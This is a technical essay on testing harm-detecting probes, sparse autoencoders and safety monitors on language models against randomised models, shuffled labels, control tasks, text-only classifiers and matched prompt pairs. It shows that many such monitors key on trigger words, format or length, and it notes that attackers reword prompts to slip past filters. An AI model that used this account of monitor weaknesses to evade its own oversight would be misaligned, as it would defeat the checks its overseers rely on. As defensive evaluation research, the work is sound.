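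Three experiments then compare probes on pretrained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. For sentiment, the probe received BERT's average hidden state at each layer for each of 1,000 film-review sentences. Every pretrained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, this means at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the pretrained model at each layer. The gap between the pretrained model and the random copies grew in later layers.

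BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe had 900 training sentences and 768 coordinates. A linear classifier with that many coordinates can usually fit any labelling of fewer than 1,536 examples, twice the number of coordinates. Unless the penalty was strong, the probe could fit the training sentences perfectly on any of the models, and the resulting noise on held-out sentences would make a real difference between the models hard to detect. More sentences might well have given a different result.

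The second task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The probes used 500 sentences and one classifier per layer, shared across all tokens. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers scored above the random-model null, and their margin over it was much smaller than their margin over always choosing the most common tag.

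The paper warns against reading this as evidence that the other layers lack grammatical information. A word's identity often indicates its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity, so a layer can fail the test and still contain everything needed for tagging. The test measures how much the pretrained model adds over the random one, so a harm detector that fails it may still be a usable word filter.

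The third experiment kept the embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and randomised only the blocks. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the average hidden state of the tokens in their names. With the embeddings alone, its predictions explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45), presumably because parts of names are typical of particular languages and regions. Passing the embeddings through the random blocks reduced R² to about 0.38 at the last layer.

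The pretrained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers they were about 25 standard deviations above the null, but the random draws vary so little that this can still be a small gain. If their standard deviation were 0.002, 25 standard deviations would be an R² gain of 0.05.

This experiment also shows why the results need a separate row for the embeddings. Random blocks lose information, so a pretrained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the null at the last layer but still predict locations less accurately than the raw embeddings. Similarly, a harm detector at layer 20 may beat 100 models with random blocks but do worse than a probe on the embedding table.

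### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The experiments of Heap and colleagues concern a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. It tries to break a hidden state x into a few meaningful parts:

z = TopK(Wₑx + b), x̂ = W_d z + c.

The first step computes a list of numbers, called latents, and sets all but the k largest to zero. The second step uses those k latents to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the hidden state x, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Heap and colleagues mostly used 64 latents per coordinate of the hidden state, with k = 32. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that makes 262,144 latents, of which 32 can be active at once. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept, such as weapons or deception, and some use individual latents as detectors.

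Nobody can inspect so many latents by hand, so a language model writes a short explanation of each one from texts that activated it. In the "fuzzing" test, the model then receives texts with some tokens marked and judges from the explanation whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The AUC of these judgements is the latent's interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues fitted autoencoders to trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with fresh noise for every token stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the hidden states of random and trained models about equally well by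 several measures.

The latents themselves were different. For each one, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over tokens,

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation. H is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models entropy rose with depth, but in randomised ones it stayed low. One latent in a random model responded to "small" and another to "tasks". These are easy to explain, so they score well. A trained model yielded a latent for phrases about economic development, which is closer to a concept.

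The explanation given above for probes is also part of the explanation here. Suppose a hidden state is a mixture Dz of many features, with only a few active at a time. A random matrix W turns it into (WD)z, a mixture of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make such mixtures look sparser. They leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

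Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that did find differences between trained and random models, with interpretability scores separating the two in one-layer transformers and autoencoders finding far more structure in trained chess models. They suggest that words already divide language into sparse, meaningful units, whereas a chess idea such as a fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. This explanation seems right to me for harm benchmarks too, where a single word often determines the label.

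They leave open whether autoencoders find something extra in trained models, and claim only that a high average score cannot show that they do. For a safety detector, an active latent labelled "weapons" is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept, because a random transformer could supply a latent for the token "bomb" with an equally good score. Counting how many different tokens activate the latent would be a sensible first check.

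A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, which makes its test similar to the random-adapter null. It fixed or constrained those parts at random values and trained the rest on pretrained Gemma and Llama models. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

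One of the baselines is less random than it sounds because training can move each feature direction, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A unit vector can therefore gain a component of length up to 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its starting direction. This is a lot of room in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Good results from this baseline show that the features can stay near their starting points, but not that learning was unnecessary.

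### Running the test on a harm detector

No published study appears to have tested a harmfulness probe on many fully randomised language models. The nearest result is an informal experiment that used difference-of-means directions to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions at successive training checkpoints of an OLMo model. The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, close to initialisation, and stayed near 1 for the rest of training. A few telltale words could explain this. An AUC of 0.95 on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that pretraining contributed anything.

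The test takes little compute. Processing 2,000 texts of 200 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. A hundred random models need 6 × 10¹⁷, or roughly an hour on a processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Every model must process the same saved texts, because a random model generates gibberish, which a detector would easily distinguish from ordinary text. The developer then repeats the choice of layer, the training and the choice of sign on each model.

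Suppose the detector reaches an AUC of 0.95 on the pretrained model and an average of 0.90 on the random ones. If the scores are normally distributed, these correspond to separations of 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations between harmful and harmless texts, so the random models achieve 78 per cent of the pretrained model's separation. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the detector catches 75 per cent of harmful texts with pretraining and 57 per cent without. Pretraining improves detection here, but the detector would still catch about three-quarters as many harmful texts using a model that had never learned any language.

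For an adapter with no trained parts, the developer should compare the spread of the AUCs around 0.5 rather than their average, because a random linear score averages 0.5 on any model. A quicker alternative is to compute |δ|/√(tr Σ), the typical separation along a random direction, for the pretrained model and for each random one. Sampling noise inflates this figure. With 100 texts per class, it is about 0.14 even if the classes are identical. The developer should therefore first subtract (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)·tr Σ from |δ|², where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the two classes.

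An untrained adapter may even do better on a randomised language model than on a pretrained one. Pretraining can produce a coordinate with huge values unrelated to harm, which adds noise to every random direction, and randomising the weights may remove it. If the adapter does better on the randomised model, its signal is very unlikely to reflect what the pretrained model has learned.

This test is too easy for some detectors, such as the monitors of Oldfield and colleagues, which use the model's probability of answering "Yes" as their score. A random model hasn't learned what "Yes" means, so before any training the score will be close to noise, and beating it is weak evidence.

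The test would, however, be informative for the Phi-2 adapter. If its dissonance score rises because the sigmoid head adds up more and more tokens, the score should also rise when a randomised Phi-2 reads the saved power-grid transcript. A randomised Phi-2 has no learned knowledge of harm, so 14 flags out of 17 in this test would rule out the idea that the adapter had uncovered knowledge that Phi-2 was suppressing.

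## Shuffle the labels and set meaningless tasks

Random adapters and random language models replace weights but keep the harm labels, so any mistake in how a developer uses the labels affects both the trained adapter and these controls. If a third of the test texts also appear in the training set, for example, the trained adapter and the controls can all score well on those texts, and the gaps between their scores may look normal. To expose such mistakes, the developer keeps the weights and either shuffles the real labels or invents labels that follow a meaningless rule.

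### Why a perfect fit means nothing

A linear probe separates hidden states with a flat boundary. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of N texts such a boundary can reproduce without error. In d dimensions the number is

S(N, d) = 2·[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items out of n. The formula assumes that the boundary passes through the origin and that any d or fewer of the hidden states are linearly independent, which copies of the same text would violate. A constant b in the probe counts as one more dimension.

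*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one text at a time. Every labelling that worked before can be extended with at least one label for the new text. Both labels work if a boundary that gives the old labels can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses one dimension, so both labels work for S(N, d−1) of the old labellings, which gives S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1).

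Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings, gives the fraction that a linear probe can reproduce. This equals the probability of fewer than d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. For 400 prompts and 4,096 dimensions that probability is 1, so the probe can reproduce any labels for those prompts, including coin flips, and perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it detects harm. A linear readout on a 64-number adapter can reproduce more than 99 per cent of the labellings of 100 texts, but only half of those of 128 and about one in eight million of those of 200.

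*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) explains Cover's result that, when d is large and N is below this limit of 2d, a boundary that fits the training labels can give a typical new point either label. Above 2d, the share of points whose label remains undetermined is 1/(N/d − 1), which is still a third when there are four times as many texts as dimensions. With 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the score of a new prompt therefore depends on which of many perfect boundaries the training procedure chooses. If that boundary works on new prompts, the two classes differ systematically.

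Häberle and Bölcskei extend Cover's count to data with low-dimensional structure. The capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans. If the hidden states for one prompt template span only 30 dimensions, a linear probe cannot reproduce most labellings of more than 60 prompts from that template. A participation ratio of 30 does not set this limit, because the count includes every direction with nonzero variance. A penalty on large weights restricts the probe more, because the probe needs large weights to use directions with little variance.

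### The label permutation test

Label shuffling is an old technique. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure, and note its wide use in computational biology. Golland and Fischl applied it to medical scans, which share the problem of many dimensions and few examples, and measured performance on held-out data. For a harm detector the steps are:

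1. List everything in the procedure that uses labels, such as the choice of layer, sign and penalty as well as the training itself.
2. Run the procedure on the real labels and record the test AUC.
3. Shuffle the labels across all the texts, including the test texts, and repeat every step on the list.
4. Do this a few hundred times and compute the p-value with the same formula as for random adapters.

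The shuffled AUCs should average about 0.5. A higher average means that test labels are leaking into the procedure. For example, a developer might pick the best of 32 layers on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. If the layers were independent, the shuffled AUCs would then average 0.58.

Shuffling the labels text by text does not reveal duplicates shared by the training and test sets. Two copies of a text get different labels about half the time, so memorising the training copy no longer helps with the test copy. To detect duplicates, the developer has to give all copies of a text the same shuffled label. If 30 per cent of the test texts have a copy in the training set, a probe that memorises those copies and guesses on the rest will then reach an AUC of about 0.75 on meaningless labels.

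A low p-value shows only that the labels are related to the texts. A classifier that used nothing but the final full stops that identified the AdvBench prompts would easily get one, and so would most random adapters with a trained readout.

### Shuffling within groups

Shuffling is valid only if the texts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping labels would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged if there were no effect. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, give the example of brain scans from siblings, who resemble each other whatever their diagnosis. Prompts from one template or turns from one conversation are similarly related. Related observations should be grouped into blocks, with only shuffles that preserve the block structure allowed. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the hypothesis and study design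 determine the blocks.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts about weapons, of which 180 are harmful, and 200 about cooking, of which 20 are harmful. A probe that recognises only the topic reaches an AUC of 0.90. If the developer shuffles the labels freely, the null results lie around 0.5 and the probe looks excellent by comparison. If the developer shuffles them only within each topic, each topic keeps its share of harmful prompts, and a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still reach about 0.90 from the topic alone. A probe trained on the true labels then has to beat 0.90, so the test measures how much it detects beyond the topic. Shuffling within groups also works for templates that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and for positions in a conversation.

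If every prompt from a template has the same label, shuffling within the template changes nothing, so the developer has to shuffle the labels of whole templates. With three harmful and three harmless templates, there are only 20 arrangements. These form ten pairs with opposite labels, and a trained probe gets the same AUC for both members of a pair, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, even with 1,000 prompts per template. Five templates of each kind lower it to 0.008. Winkler and colleagues allow whole blocks to be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure, so the templates should contain equal numbers of prompts. They also warn that such restrictions can make real effects harder to detect.

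### Meaningless labels that follow a rule

A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to new texts. A probe trained on the real labels can therefore pass the permutation test by memorising which words or templates go with which label, because those associations do carry over. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control task to test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The labels are meaningless, but a probe that recognises words can learn them and apply them to new sentences.

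"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task gave each distinct word one random tag, drawn with the same overall frequencies as the real tags. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

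| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Their high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar than the linear probe's is. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6 against 97.2) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may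 arise because word identity is easier to extract from it.

To test a harm detector, the developer can flip a coin for each prompt template or topic and give all its prompts the resulting label. Each template or topic should have prompts in both the training and test sets. The developer then trains the same detector on these labels, repeats this with about 20 sets of coin flips, and subtracts the average coin-flip AUC from the AUC for harm. If the detector scores 0.96 for harm and 0.94 for coin flips, recognising templates or topics could explain nearly all of its performance.

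The number of templates matters because of Cover's result. If the hidden states of 40 templates form 40 tight clusters in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can learn any of the 2⁴⁰ labellings, and its selectivity will be close to zero however well it detects harm. A readout on a 64-number adapter has the same problem until there are well over 128 templates. Hewitt and Liang used a vocabulary of many thousands of words and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so their linear probe could fail to learn random labels.

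Holding out whole templates for testing is better when there are few of them. The coin flips for the held-out templates are independent of those for the training templates, so the control AUC should average 0.5. If it is clearly higher, some templates on opposite sides of the split are probably near-copies that received the same label. If the harm AUC stays high on the held-out templates, memorising the training templates cannot explain it, but words shared by the two sets still might.

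### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks because giving every word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution is then a look-up table that returns the tag from the training set and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language.

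They argue that a probe should estimate how much information the hidden states R carry about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is what remains of it once R is known. Any probe's prediction error gives an upper limit on H(T | R), and the best probe gives the tightest one, so in their view one should always use the most accurate probe. Learning the task and extracting the information are then the same thing.

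Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and nothing about the model, because hidden states hold no more information about a label than the text does. They suggest measuring how much more information about the label T comes from the hidden state R than from c(R), where the control function c removes part of R. This gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). With a control that kept only the identity of each word, BERT's hidden states gave a positive gain for part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages.

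Their objection is weaker for harm detection. A word's usual part of speech is real knowledge about it, and that knowledge remains useful because new sentences mostly use the same words. But people who attack a safety filter choose wording to avoid whatever it has memorised. A detector with low selectivity can still be a good filter for familiar attacks, so developers should respond to low selectivity by testing on new templates, not by trying to optimise selectivity. The gain over a control function corresponds to the comparison with a classifier that sees only words.

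Pimentel and colleagues also concede that what many researchers want to measure is how easily a probe can extract the information, and that they have no definition of this. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of n texts, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

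L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their hidden states),

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels.

Take 800 prompts with harm labels, which cost 800 bits without compression. The bits per label in this example are invented.

| Block | Harm labels | One coin flip per template |
|---|---|---|
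| First 100 prompts | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Next 100 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 100 × 0.95 = 95 |
| Next 200 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| Last 400 | 400 × 0.25 = 100 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Total bits | 340 | 555 |

Encoding a label in 0.6 bits means the probe typically gave the correct label a probability of 0.66. The two probes might reach the same accuracy when trained on all 800 prompts, but the harm labels need fewer bits because the probe learned them from fewer examples. Labels set by a separate coin flip for each prompt would take at least 800 bits on average to encode.

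In ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, Voita and Titov found that the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). The real tags still had the better (shorter) description length, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Voita and Titov also tried a code that directly counts the probe's weights in the description length and removes units the probe does not need. It cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random tags.

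Description length can also show the difference between trained and randomised language models more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's layers above the embeddings with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy dropped only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but description length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. One drawback for detectors is that an overconfident probe's mistakes add many bits, even if it ranks the texts well enough to have a high AUC. Labels that follow text length or topic also take as few bits to encode as labels that follow harm.

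### When the model helps with the meaningless task

A language model can help a probe with control tasks, which are supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) turned part-of-speech tagging into a question for GPT-2. They kept the model frozen and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text, expecting this method to learn little by itself. It reached 94.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags. On random tags it reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 for a probe with hidden layers and 48.8 for a linear probe. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three.

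On a GPT-2 with random weights, the ranking reversed. Prompting scored 13.1 per cent on the real tags, barely more than always guessing the most common tag would, while the probe with hidden layers scored 47.9. Prompting's accuracy on the random tags fell to 7.7 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Pretrained GPT-2 recognises words well, and a trained prefix can apparently use that ability to learn an arbitrary rule.

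An adapter that feeds back into the model, which Li and colleagues compare to a trained prefix, may score well on a control task that assigns each template's label by coin flip. Even an adapter with few parameters may do so, because the frozen model already recognises the templates. Running the control task on a randomised model as well shows how much of the memorising depends on pretraining.

### Separating position from content

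Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a problem that also affects safety monitors. They had two models solve questions step by step and saved the hidden state at each token. They then inserted each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this label for questions outside their training set, with an average AUC of 0.836 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B over 25 tasks.

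Earlier states recover more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by identifying a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Another, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes.

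| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position | Within-position selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The success rate of each position therefore explains only a small part of the AUC. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was just 0.042 for Qwen on a task about causal judgements. A probe could still pass this control by detecting easy questions, whose states may recover more often at every position. Shuffling labels among states from the same question would test for that.

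Probes also transferred better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. The comparison covered 600 ordered pairs of tasks, but pairs that share a task are not independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than among individual pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

A monitor for agents has the same problem if harmful actions tend to come late in a transcript, because it could score well from position alone. Shuffling harm labels among actions at the same turn in different transcripts gives the corresponding null.

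### If no part of the detector was trained

A detector with a random adapter and a random readout has not fitted any labels, so Cover's result does not apply and retraining on shuffled labels is impossible. Its selectivity is uninformative too. Over many sets of coin flips, the average control AUC of any fixed score is 0.5, so selectivity is just the real AUC minus 0.5. (If only the readout was trained, all the tests above apply to the readout.)

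The developer can still run a permutation test on the choices made while looking at the labels. This requires the scores from every seed, layer and summary statistic tried, including the discarded ones. For each shuffle of the labels, the developer picks the best version and sign by the original rule and records its AUC. Shuffling doesn't change the scores, so thousands of shuffles take seconds.

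Suppose someone computes two summary statistics for each of ten seeds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and counts either high or low values as a sign of harm. If the 20 sets of scores are independent, the best AUC under shuffled labels averages 0.59 and exceeds 0.62 in one shuffle in 20. A reported AUC of 0.60 would then be unremarkable, although a single score fixed in advance would reach 0.60 by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

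Shuffling the labels cannot test the original Phi-2 run if all 17 steps count as harmful, because every shuffle returns the same labels. It can test the rerun proposed earlier, whose scenarios mix harmful and harmless steps. But shuffling cannot repeat unrecorded choices, such as the months of adjustments to the adapter's design, so the rerun also needs scenarios written after the design was final.

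## Test against wording, topic and length

A detector can beat random adapters, randomised language models and shuffled labels and still respond only to words like "bomb". In most benchmarks, alarming words, topics and prompt formats correlate with the harm labels, so a trained detector can learn them and outscore random adapters. Shuffling the labels removes these correlations along with any link to harm, so it can't show which of the two the detector learned. Pretraining lets the detector generalise from one dangerous word to others, which helps it outscore detectors built on randomised models. Control tasks can show that a detector has memorised templates, but not that it relies on words shared by all the harmful templates.

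Such features also affect the output of a random projection. As with harm, a change of topic or format that moves the hidden states by a vector a typically moves a random score by |a|/√k, where k is the number of equally spread directions. Random weights aren't tuned to any particular kind of change, so the largest change usually determines the score. Length can determine it in the same way, as it may have in the Phi-2 adapter.

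### Train classifiers on the text alone

The basic control is a classifier that gets the text and no hidden states. The developer trains it on the same labels as the detector and tests it on the same split. Tsatsos used four versions, based on single words, on words plus neighbouring pairs, on sequences of three to five characters, and on the number of characters alone. The first three are logistic regressions on counts with TF-IDF weights, which give rare words more influence. In a common version, a word that occurs n times in a text gets the weight

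(1 + ln n)·ln(N/m),

where m of the N training texts contain the word.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds hand-made features such as digits, commas, capitalised words and whether the text ends in a question mark. It credits a probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline. The probe's score is its peak across layers, so anyone copying this rule should choose the layer on validation texts.

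Probes often outperform text-only classifiers by only a small margin. Lee and Kondor found that a TF-IDF classifier reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). For sentiment it reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a probe, because word counts miss phrases like "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that text alone came within 0.01 to 0.08 of probes trained to detect flattering agreement.

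A text classifier also needs more labels than a probe. Lee and Kondor's toxicity baseline scored 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. A probe's lead on a few hundred prompts may therefore come from word similarities already encoded in the language model, and it may shrink as the training set grows. Plotting both scores against the number of labels would show whether it does.

### Harmless requests in a harmful format

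Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn surface patterns. They trained support vector machine classifiers on the last token's hidden state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one harmful dataset and one harmless one for each training set. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in each class, reached 84 to 100 per cent on the same splits, with most results above 95 per cent.

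The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. After training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful datasets, they correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of the harmless prompts in Dolly. But they caught at most 31 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43 per cent of those in AdvBench, and some caught almost none. Larger models were no better. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the probes ranked prompts poorly or the threshold was misplaced. If a probe's scores all drop on a new dataset, it can miss every harmful prompt and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. An AUC on the same prompts would have measured the ranking separately.

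Wang and colleagues next used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of each harmful prompt while preserving its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the cleaned ones. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes flagged at most 17 per cent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

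The cleaning experiment is convincing evidence that format affects these probes. The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret because a language model also wrote most of Alpaca's instructions, so paraphrasing may have moved the prompts towards that style. The experiment also lacks paraphrases of the original harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether a probe would still detect a harmful request in an unfamiliar format.

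These results also do not show that the hidden states lack information about harm. The training sets contained few or no harmless prompts in the harmful format, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on format. In plots of the main principal components, the harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell into the same clusters. Format therefore seems to change the hidden states more than harm does, and random directions would mostly pick up format too.

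Wang and colleagues argue that the models do understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5 to 100 per cent of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original datasets, where wording alone is nearly enough to classify a prompt. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been more informative.

### One matched pair and a random detector

A matched pair keeps the topic and the alarming words and changes only whether the request is harmful. Take three questions:

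- How can I polish my own car?
- How can I break into my own car?
- How can I break into a stranger's car?

If a request changes from polishing "my own" property to breaking into it, the topic changes and the words become more alarming, but the request stays harmless. Changing "my own" to "a stranger's" then makes it harmful. An ordinary benchmark compares questions about polishing with questions about robbing strangers, so the topic and wording change along with the harmfulness.

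Suppose that, across many such triples, the change of topic moves the average hidden state by a vector a of length 3, and the change in harm moves it by a perpendicular vector b of length 1, in units of the spread within each group. The states spread equally over ten directions. For a random direction w of length 1, w·a then typically has size 0.95 and w·b has size 0.32. Suppose one seed gives w·a = 0.9 and w·b = −0.2.

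| Comparison | Difference in mean score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's car against polishing | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Breaking into own car against polishing | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Stranger's car against own car | −0.2 | 0.44 |

The first row looks like a weak harm detector that needed no training. In the last row, the same detector scores people locked out of their own cars slightly higher than thieves. Such reversals are common among random directions. Even with the sign chosen so that the first AUC is above 0.5, only about 60 per cent of random directions also score the harmful half of the matched pairs higher on average.

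A detector trained on the ordinary benchmark still does poorly on the matched pairs. The direction a + b best separates the stranger's-car examples from the polishing examples, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on the matched pairs is only 0.59. A detector trained on the matched pairs could reach 0.76 from the same hidden states.

Comparing paired texts is also more sensitive than comparing two unrelated groups, because the content that the texts in a pair share cancels out. Suppose harm raises the score by 0.4, shared content shifts both scores in a pair by an amount with a standard deviation of 1, and each text adds its own variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful text then scores higher in 92 per cent of pairs, but the AUC over all the texts is only 0.61, and a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the harmless texts catches about 10 per cent of the harmful ones. *The Entanglement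 Wall* (2026) describes this pattern for trained probes on 70 pairs with a shared topic and similar wording. The harmful request can score above its partner, but scores overlap across pairs, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones. The share of correctly ordered pairs is evidence about information in the hidden states, but the overall figures are needed to judge whether the score would work as a filter.

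If the harmful edits all move the hidden states in a similar direction, most seeds will get either well over half of the pairs right or well over half wrong. If the edits have nothing in common, each seed will get about half right.

### Giveaway words in matched pairs

A shared direction may still come from a single word. If only the harmless half of each pair contains "my own", a classifier that looks for "own" gets a perfect score. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes this problem at scale and required each harmless twin to keep the harmful request's form and as many of its words as possible. For each word, the procedure counts how many pairs have it only in the harmful text and how many only in the harmless text. It also rejects pairs with obvious giveaways, such as "hack" or "untraceable" in the harmful text or "without getting caught" in the harmless one.

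New words still gave away the label. By the end, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side, while "own" favoured the harmless side by 14,815 pairs. Matched pairs therefore need their own text-only classifier, tested on pairs it was not trained on. They also need a label check, since swapping a noun may leave a harmful request harmful. The check in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* flagged 5.26 per cent of pairs, mostly because the harmful side looked too mild or unclear.

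Filtering existing prompts is an alternative to writing pairs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful jailbreak prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a TF-IDF classifier separated least well from harmless ones. This removes prompts that are easy to identify by their vocabulary, but it may also favour mislabelled prompts, because a harmless prompt labelled harmful is hard to tell from other harmless ones. A probe's lead over TF-IDF on the filtered set is partly a result of the filtering, which selects texts on which TF-IDF fails. A different kind of text classifier, trained after the filtering, would be a fairer baseline.

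### XSTest and OR-Bench

The prompt about the Python process comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite with 250 safe questions of ten types, including figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions that are minimal edits of the safe ones, such as "kill a person". The suite was meant to catch chatbots that refuse harmless requests, but it also suits a comparison with text-only classifiers because the safe and unsafe questions both contain the alarming words.

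Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest and tested them only on types of question they had not seen. Each safe type shared a group with its unsafe counterpart, making eight groups, so a probe could not learn the alarming words of one type from the other. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on four base models. The best text classifier, which used character sequences, reached 0.728, and one that used single words reached 0.679.

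The probes beat the best text classifier in all eight groups on all four models. This is good evidence against the strong reading of Wang and colleagues' results, that probes can detect only trigger words and format. The difference in training data probably matters most, since a probe that relies on alarming words does poorly on XSTest. But 450 prompts are few for a word classifier, so text alone might give a score above 0.728. Prompt length had an AUC of 0.508 overall, but it ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 in individual groups.

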